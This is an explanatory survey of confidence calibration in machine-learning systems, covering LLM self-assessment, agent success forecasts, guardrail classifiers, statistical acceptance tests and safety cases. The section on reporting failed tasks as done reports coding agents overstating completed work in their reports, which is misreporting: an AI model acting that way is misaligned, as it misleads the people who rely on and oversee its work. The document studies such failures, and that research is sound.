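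Reward training can also make token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on recorded attempts at tasks in three simulated environments. Before training, the entropy of the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training cut this entropy to about a sixth of its earlier value, and the entropy's AUROC fell to 0.40 and 0.43, worse than chance, in two of the environments. Agreement between repeated answers probably becomes less reliable too, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will repeat that answer whether it is right or wrong.

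### What trained self-assessment learns

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models with probes to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the correct option. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training and 0.73 for the probes' confidence after training.

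The researchers then checked whether the trained confidence really followed accuracy or only consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option gets all the probability. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88.

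On arithmetic questions close to the training data, one model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across all the models, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

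Trained confidence therefore stays high for errors that the model would make every time, which are the errors a handover rule needs to catch. Yax and colleagues suspect that no signal from inside the model can reveal these errors, because a network can encode a false claim as strongly as a true one. Their evidence comes from factual questions that the models answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

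### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The paper ranks Claude Opus 4.6 as the best-calibrated model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate (82.7%). This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because both models' Brier scores round to 0.103 and the Brier score also reflects accuracy. The lower end of the ranking is more convincing, because five models with reasonable accuracy did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored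 0.367, about the same as a model that always stated 95% confidence and was right 60% of the time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

Newer models can still be badly calibrated on unusual material. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages. The youngest writer had the most formal style. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. In five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The study used only three texts, chosen because their style misleads, so it identifies a condition that triggers the failure but gives little evidence of how often models meet that condition.

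### The 100-conjecture study

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on much harder work. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. An audit removed eight conjectures that were already settled and five with faulty wording. Over the next three weeks, the model settled 9 of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

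| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The mean stated chance was 0.617 and the observed rate was 0.103, a gap of 0.514. Someone who took the stated probabilities literally would have expected about 54 solutions. The ECE was 0.513, which matches the gap apart from rounding. ECE is never smaller than this gap, and the two are equal when every band errs in the same direction, so the error was almost entirely overconfidence.

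The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones. With only nine successes, though, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and it is even less certain because some of the conjectures had similar proofs.

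Selection probably explains part of the overconfidence. The model picked the conjectures that looked most solvable to it, so the optimiser's curse applies, and its forecasts for conjectures chosen by somebody else might be less inflated. But agents that choose their own tasks or methods select in the same way. The study also found a more specific cause. The model often treated a plausible first reduction of the problem as nearly a full proof.

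### Three hazards for agents

An agent acts on its own confidence estimates, so overconfidence can lead to harm even if no person sees them. Estimates that are too high create three hazards.

| Hazard | Estimate that is too high | Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing outside its competence | Chance of completing the task | A half-changed system, wasted time | Direct for the estimate, inferred for the decision to continue |
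| Taking an irreversible step without asking | Chance that the step is what the user wants | Deleted data, a message to the wrong person | Mostly inferred from question-answering tests and single actions |
| Reporting a failed task as done | Chance that the result meets the request | Somebody relies on faulty work | Direct, from comparing reports with the work |

### Continuing outside its competence

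In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through typed commands, for example to repair software or set up a server. Each model read a task description and stated its chance of success before starting. The researchers compared these forecasts with the results on two sets of tasks, TBLite and the harder TB2.1.

| Model | Success, TBLite | Forecast too high by | Success, TB2.1 | Forecast too high by |
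|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (large) | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B (small) | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On TBLite, the average forecasts were about 86%, 77% and 80%, although the weakest model succeeded little more than half as often as the strongest. On one server task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A system that starts with a cheap model and passes a task to a stronger one only when the forecast is low would have left this task with Qwen3.5-9B.

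The study measured the forecasts but not what an agent does with them. Whether an agent with a better forecast would stop or ask for help depends on its instructions, so this part of the hazard is still an inference.

Training can improve such forecasts. Hathidara rewarded an agent at each step for stating the probability that the whole task would succeed. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, this reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. Most of the gain came from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones at the start, and it remained difficult to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Aggregate scores can also overstate the method's performance, because long attempts usually fail. In the tests on recorded attempts, the step number and output length alone predicted success in ALFWorld with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.681 for the trained confidence.

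A model's track record can also help correct its stated confidence. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stores each past task with the model's stated confidence and the result. For a new task, it looks at past tasks where the model stated a similar confidence, picks the 50 most similar to the new one, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then gives the model this record, has it state its confidence again, and averages the two numbers. If the model stated 90% confidence on similar tasks but succeeded in 60% of them, the estimate moves towards 60%.

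In 23 of 24 comparisons, this method ranked right and wrong results at least as well as agreement among ten answers, with a tenth of the computation needed to generate them. Withholding the least confident 10% of agent tasks raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 points. The maximum possible gain was 8.9 points, for an agent that succeeds in 80% of its tasks, the highest rate in the comparison. The method needs graded results from similar tasks, so it is of little use for new kinds of tasks.

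### Why confidence in single steps is a poor guide

Suppose a task has two steps, and an error in either ruins it. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two successes. With a 90% chance for each step, the result is 81% if the steps are independent, but it can be anything from 80% to 90%. The range widens with more steps, as it did for the robot that relied on nine predicted regions in a row. An agent that takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, could complete anywhere from none to 95% of its tasks, even if its confidence in every single step were perfectly calibrated.

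Lin and colleagues ran two small models on ALFWorld tasks of up to 50 steps. A built-in planner gave the shortest way to finish from any position, so the researchers could count a step as an error if it made the remaining plan longer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
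| Stated confidence in that step | 86% | 84% |
| Tasks completed despite an error | 10% | 8% |
| Forecast for the whole task, steps 1–10 | 12 points too low | 30 points too high |
| Forecast for the whole task, steps 41–50 | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |

The agent made its first errors early and with high confidence. In about 60% of these attempts, it later got back to where it had been before the error, but by then it had usually used too many of its 50 steps. Each later step may have been right, and the agent's high confidence in it justified, even though the task could no longer succeed.

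Forecasts of success on the whole task were worst near the end, because most successful attempts had already finished and the models did not lower their forecasts enough for the attempts still running. The number of steps taken predicted the outcome better, with an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.533 for Qwen's forecasts and 0.293 for Llama's. Llama tended to give higher forecasts to its failing attempts than to its successful ones. Recalibration brought Llama's calibration error almost to zero, but only by giving nearly every attempt the same low chance of success.

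More capable models can also be overconfident. On shorter research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly, compared with 66% for an older and smaller Qwen model, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). Gemini's forecasts were too high at every step.

### Taking an irreversible step without asking

The same level of confidence can be enough to justify one action but not another. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. They define the advantage of intervening as the expected value if somebody intervenes minus the expected value if the agent continues.

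For example, suppose that asking the user takes 1 unit of time and always prevents the error. Opening a wrong file wastes 2 units, and misdirecting an email wastes 200. If the agent is well calibrated and 95% confident in both cases, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.1 units for the file and 10 for the email. The agent should open the file without asking, but it should ask before sending the email unless its confidence is above 99.5%. A benchmark of 200 questions can't show that a confidence of 99.5% is justified, because even if the agent answered all 200 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

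An agent also needs to distinguish doubt about its own action from doubt about the request. If a user asks for "a shirt" without a size or colour, the agent may be sure that it can buy a shirt but cannot know which one to buy. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent state one number for its confidence in the action and another for its uncertainty about the request at each step. If its uncertainty about the request reaches a set threshold, the system asks the user for clarification, however confident the agent is in the action.

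Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of questions to the user that were necessary) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the household tasks, stating two numbers gave an average F1 73% higher than stating a single confidence, and 36% higher than a method that also keeps earlier confidence values in the agent's memory. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67, and any real system should beat that. The tests measure whether agents notice missing details, but they don't include a harmful action that nobody can undo.

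Clicks on a screen come closer to such actions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared 27 ways of estimating whether a model was about to click in the wrong place, using four open models and four datasets. Errors were common. GPT-5.4, one of three commercial models they also tested, clicked correctly 87% of the time on an easy dataset and 37% on a hard one.

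No estimation method was best everywhere. The rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of open models and datasets, but only 0.08 between open and commercial models, so results from open models were almost no help in choosing a method for a commercial one. Kumar and colleagues also drew conformal regions around the predicted clicks. Good uncertainty estimates made the regions 40% to 60% smaller, but coverage could fall when the test conditions differed from those used for calibration. They scored single clicks against a known target and did not record what a wrong click would have done. Researchers can therefore still only infer, from these tests and from tests on questions, how often overconfidence makes agents delete or send something by mistake.

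### Reporting a failed task as done

Readers will take an agent's report of "All tasks complete" to mean that the agent is nearly certain, even though it gives no percentage. Researchers can check such reports by comparing them with the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified unfaithful claims in these reports and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The largest group, 110 claims, presented work as complete although some requirements were unfinished. In one case, an agent had to make sure that a database's new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported success, but under certain conditions its code stopped before checking the indexes. These figures do not measure how often agents make unfaithful claims.

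*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked coding agents to review files and checked whether they accurately reported how much they had reviewed. Agents from different providers and with different levels of capability gave misleading reports. The paper cites evidence that training can favour apparent success over honesty. If an agent's internal signals already indicate that the work is unfinished, better calibration would not correct the report, because the error arises when the agent turns its estimate into text.

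Some false reports come from wrong estimates. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B judge 32 of its own attempts at one task, and it rated 31 as successful when only 1 was. Across all the TBLite tasks, picking one of Qwen's attempts at random gave a success rate of 42%. The rate was 54% when Qwen chose among its own 32 attempts and 65% when the stronger GLM-5.2 chose. Picking a successful attempt whenever one existed would have given 85%, so a stronger model can catch some of the errors, but far from all.

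*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's progress report is useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the only evidence when software can check the state directly. It cites an audit in which false reports of success were about ten times rarer in the one area where an independent simulator could verify the result. Relying on reports can also mean stopping an agent because it failed to report. In one of the paper's setups, the system stopped 22.7% of attempts because the agent had left out a required progress marker, and only 1.6% because the agent claimed too early that it had finished.

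### Safety classifiers that screen text

Many companies run a separate model, called a guardrail, that screens the text going into or coming out of a language model. The system blocks text that the guardrail labels unsafe with high confidence, passes text that it labels safe with high confidence, and sends the rest to a person for review. An overconfident guardrail can therefore let harmful text through or block harmless text without review, while an underconfident one gives people more text to review than necessary.

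*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on formats missing from their training, such as records of an agent's actions or text that had to be judged against a new policy. Every public guardrail tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one such format. The test measured miscalibration directly, on labelled text, but how much harmful text would get past a real product also depends on the product's thresholds and reviewers.

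Pham and colleagues therefore penalise overconfidence more heavily during training. They show the model each case in several formats. Let c be its confidence in its answer for one format, and r the average probability that it gives to the correct answer in the others. Leaving out two small tolerance margins, the penalty is

λ_over × max(0, c − r)² + λ_under × max(0, r − c)²,

with λ_over larger than λ_under. Their argument is that a reviewer can still deal with a case where confidence is too low, whereas nobody looks at a confident error.

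With a heavier penalty for overconfidence, the confidence is no longer a calibrated probability. Suppose that r is 60% for half of a group of similar cases and 90% for the other half, and that λ_over is four times λ_under. The penalty is then lowest at a confidence of 66%, although the average of r is 75%. A company that also sets a cautious threshold will apply caution twice and send more text to reviewers than it intended. It can avoid this by keeping the probabilities calibrated and being cautious only in the threshold, but that works only for formats on which somebody has checked the calibration. The heavier penalty is therefore easiest to justify for formats that nobody has tested yet.

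The penalty is also the same whether the model is overconfident in "safe" or in "unsafe." If the hazard is that harmful text gets through, developers should apply the heavier weight only where the model underestimates the risk.

On three benchmarks with new formats, the full training method lowered the ECE by 35 points on average and raised F1 by 45 points. A model that makes far fewer errors has less room for overconfidence, so part of the drop in ECE probably comes from better classification rather than the penalty.

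## Setting an acceptance criterion and showing that it is met

A hazard statement describes how a wrong estimate leads to an injury. Engineers can't test a product against it until they decide how often the error may happen. No finite test can show that an error never happens, so they need a limit on the rate of confident errors, which they can derive from the rate of harm they are prepared to tolerate.

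### From tolerable harm to a limit on errors

This example uses the dusk hazard, in which the car hits a pedestrian in dark clothes because the detector's score is too low. All the figures in this calculation are invented.

1. **Tolerable rate of harm.** The manufacturer accepts at most one such collision in 100 million hours of driving. For a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, that means three collisions a year.
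2. **Exposure.** Such a pedestrian is in a car's path once in 10,000 hours, or 30,000 times a year across the fleet.
3. **Share of errors that lead to harm.** A confident error here means that the pedestrian score stays below 30% for more than 2 seconds. The driver also fails to brake in half of these cases, and in a fifth of those the pedestrian doesn't get out of the way. So 10% of confident errors end in a collision.
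4. **Limit on confident errors.** This follows from the first three figures:

limit = tolerable rate / (encounters per hour × share of errors that lead to harm) = 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.1) = 10⁻³.

The detector may make a confident error in at most 0.1% of encounters. The fault tree for this hazard used an assumed rate of 2%, which is 20 times that limit.

5. **Test population.** The test uses encounters in twilight, between 0.0011 and 10.8 lux, with many different pedestrians, places and evenings. One encounter counts as one trial, however many video frames it contains.
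6. **Statistical confidence.** The manufacturer wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is within the limit.

The resulting requirement is that in 3,000 independent encounters of this kind, the score never stays below 30% for more than 2 seconds.

The limit depends on all three inputs. In a driverless taxi, there is no driver to brake, so 20% of confident errors would end in a collision and the limit would fall to 0.05%. Engineers rarely know these inputs exactly, so they should use the high end of the plausible range for exposure and for the share of errors that lead to harm. They also need a separate limit on needless braking, because a detector that always reports a pedestrian would pass this test.

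### What a test without errors proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3%, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no errors. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. If any errors occur, more trials are needed to show that the same limit is met.

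| Errors in the test | 95% upper limit | Trials for a limit of 0.1% | Trials for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,750 | 4.75 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials but would extend the test to 4,750 after seeing one error, a detector exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Retraining the detector on the failed encounter and running the same recordings again is worse, because the recordings are no longer an independent test.

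A short test also often fails good products. A detector with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. The second detector would have a 97% chance of passing the longer test that allows two errors in 6,300 trials, so the extra trials may be worth running.

At one encounter per 10,000 hours of ordinary driving, collecting 3,000 of them would take 30 million hours. The engineers will probably stage the encounters on a test track with dummies instead, and then have to show that the detector responds to a dummy as it would to a person.

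### Checking a stated confidence of 99.9%

The same arithmetic applies to a model that gives 99.9% confidence. If this confidence is correct, the model is wrong on average once in 1,000 such answers, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 answers contain no errors. A test of 1,000 answers with no errors shows only that the model is right at least 99.7% of the time. The difference between 99.9% and 99.7% would barely change the expected calibration error, but it triples the number of wrong answers.

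Only answers that the model gives with 99.9% confidence count as trials. If three in ten answers qualify, the testers need 10,000 labelled cases to get 3,000 trials. The labels must also be more accurate than the model's answers. If annotators mislabel 0.5% of cases, most of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, and the testers won't notice cases where the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

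Assessing calibration over the whole scale requires a different sample size. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without to assess moderate calibration. For smaller datasets, they suggest that the calibration intercept and slope may be preferable to a flexible curve, which was unstable in their simulations with 100 test patients. Even 200 events are hard to collect when the event is rare, and the large New York study of Epic's sepsis model for children had slightly fewer.

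A dataset of 200 trials can reveal a gap of 10 percentage points between predicted probability and observed frequency in the middle of the probability scale. It can't support a claim of 99.9% accuracy, because even 200 trials without an error are consistent with an error rate of 1.5%.

### Repeated views of the same case

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the engineers count video frames, and their 3,000 frames come from 100 encounters with 30 frames each. A rough correction is

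effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same encounter. If ρ is 0.9, the 3,000 frames are worth about 111 independent trials, and the upper limit is 2.7% instead of 0.1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 0.4%.

A test without errors gives no information about ρ because there are no errors to compare, so the cautious choice is to count each encounter once. Separate encounters can also be correlated, for example if engineers recorded them all on the same wet evening with the same camera.

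### How a safety case uses a test result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support or refute each of them. For the detector, the structure might be:

- Collisions from this hazard occur at most once in 100 million hours.
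  - Encounters occur at most once in 10,000 hours (evidence: fleet recordings).
  - At most 10% of confident errors lead to a collision (evidence: driver studies and accident data).
  - Confident errors occur in at most 0.1% of encounters (evidence: 3,000 trials without an error).
  - The trials resemble real encounters (evidence: a comparison of test and road recordings).

The test result supports one branch. If the first three of the narrower claims each hold with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To have 95% confidence in all three together, about 98.3% confidence in each is required, which raises the number of error-free trials from 3,000 to about 4,100.

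Bloomfield and colleagues also write down reasons to doubt the case, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a confident error reported from the road. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that every dummy wore the same jacket. A software update after the test is another, because the 3,000 trials tested a different detector. The engineers respond to defeaters by adding evidence, narrowing the claim or changing the product.

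### Test results as uncertain evidence

A single figure for performance leaves out how much evidence is behind it. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, address this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

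The three add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true success rate.

Their example is a network that recognised 470 of 480 images of construction signs, a recall of 98%. They give 95.6% to 99.1% as the 95% range for the true recall, but for these counts that is the 99% range, and the 95% range is 96.2% to 98.9%. They then discount the result by the network's Brier score, which widens the range to 94% to 99.4%, and recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. Gaps in the test data widen the range further. Its lower end falls to 91% if the data cover 99% of the planned combinations of conditions, and to 70% if they cover 90%.

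They conclude that single figures overstate performance, and the allowance for sample size supports this. That allowance may even be too small. If the test images come in series of about 30, as this dataset's training images do, the 480 images show only about 16 physical signs, and all ten misses could involve the same sign.

The discount for calibration is harder to justify. The Brier score also measures refinement, and the count of ten misses already includes any sign the network missed because of bad probabilities. The discount is also severe. A Brier score of about 0.0045 reduces the evidence from 480 images to the equivalent of about 230, and at that score no number of images can count as more than about 450. Even if the network missed nothing in a million images, the upper limit on its miss rate could not fall below about 0.7%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that someone still has to check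 how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

### Estimating performance by situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) apply the same logic separately to each driving situation. They tested an object detector on the validation images of a large driving dataset and counted how many people it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
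|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for 22 of 24,650 cases. If the detector had missed everyone in them, the pooled recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. With so few cases, the true recall in these conditions could be from about 10% to 44%, so the first step is to collect more cases or to keep the car off the road then.

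The method also combines the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The estimate is again 65%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled figure, as if the test had contained about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how common each one is.

When data are very scarce, the estimate depends mainly on the starting assumption. The test contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The estimated recall is 33% with a neutral assumption and 60% with an optimistic one (a base rate of 0.9), even though the detector missed the only truck. A safety case should therefore use the cautious end of the range for such situations.

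The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions define 1,024 situations, so running 3,000 trials in each would take about 3 million trials. The paper also notes that errors may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night, and that the overall estimate doesn't cover situations nobody defined.

### Updating the case in operation

A safety case can become wrong after launch if traffic, weather or the software changes. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case, and the claim is in doubt if the measurement crosses the threshold.

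In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) tested a way to use such indicators to update confidence. Their example is a traffic-cone detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones before launch. In operation, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones, and the software evaluates ten frames at a time.

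The researchers' rule adds new results to the old ones and also shifts belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs. Adding the results alone would lower the estimate too slowly. If five of ten new frames were violations, the estimated success rate would fall only from 95.6% to 95.4%, because the old evidence outweighs the new. In simulation, belief in the claim fell immediately after a violation, then recovered slowly if no more occurred.

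This makes the number useful as an alarm, but it is no longer an ordinary estimate of the success rate. The researchers say they put responsiveness ahead of exact Bayesian updating. They also assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although a badly placed cone may stay in view for several groups.

The simulator provided the true position of every cone, which is not available to a car on the road. The National Academies point out, however, that within seconds of predicting where a pedestrian will go, a car can observe where the pedestrian went, so the software can recalibrate such predictions while driving. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the manufacturer needs another source of ground truth, such as a second sensor or the driver's braking.

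### What standards and regulators ask for

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its clauses cover deriving requirements "to manage uncertainty", designing metrics and thresholds, the role of quantitative targets, and re-evaluating the safety argument periodically in operation. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive requirements from the safety requirements on the AI system, a definition of its inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation, among other things. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

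*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the tolerable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but may hand control back to the driver. The 0.1% limit for the dusk detector is such an error rate, and developers would have to derive it before they could apply the standard's advice on metrics.

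The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, treats estimating and validating uncertainty as part of the safety assessment. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes them as a generic framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to individual fields of aviation.

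The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant patient groups.

A general rule could hardly set one limit for all products, because the right limit depends on exposure and on the harm an error causes. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a German assessment catalogue, therefore starts with the question of whether an application needs an uncertainty estimate and how good it has to be. For quality control in a factory, the estimate should be good enough to avoid rejecting too many products or testing too many by hand, but an assessor can't apply this criterion until someone has set a number for "too many".

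### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some researchers want to calculate confidence for a whole safety case. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) assign an opinion in subjective logic to every claim and to every step from evidence to claim. In their example, the evidence is certain, but each step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives a belief of 0.86 in the top claim. Engineers can use the calculation to see which steps reduce confidence the most, and can repeat it after every change to the product.

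The researchers chose the value of 0.95 for the example, but in a real case experts would often supply such values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) objects that such methods need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, so the results are uncertain and partly subjective. Herd, Kelly and colleagues add that some of their rules assume independent evidence, while in practice several metrics often come from the same dataset or model. They also report that few practitioners use numerical methods, mainly because of the effort and the lack of guidance.

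*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) cites a 2017 review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who showed that the techniques proposed for quantifying confidence can give implausible results. They concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may go into service. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating confidence as a research topic. In many situations they would instead address the defeaters one by one until none raises significant doubt, then describe the resulting confidence in words, such as "adequate".

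The sceptics have the better argument about the overall number. The 95% from a test of 3,000 independent trials has a definite meaning, because a detector above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. A belief of 0.86 in a safety case can't be checked in a comparable way. That would require collecting many safety cases with the same score and finding out how many of their top claims were true, and serious accidents are too rare for that. But the word "adequate" can't be checked this way either, and it leaves unstated the assumptions that a calculation makes explicit. Engineers can reasonably use the calculation to find the weakest step in an argument, as long as they don't treat the 0.86 as a measured probability that the product is safe.
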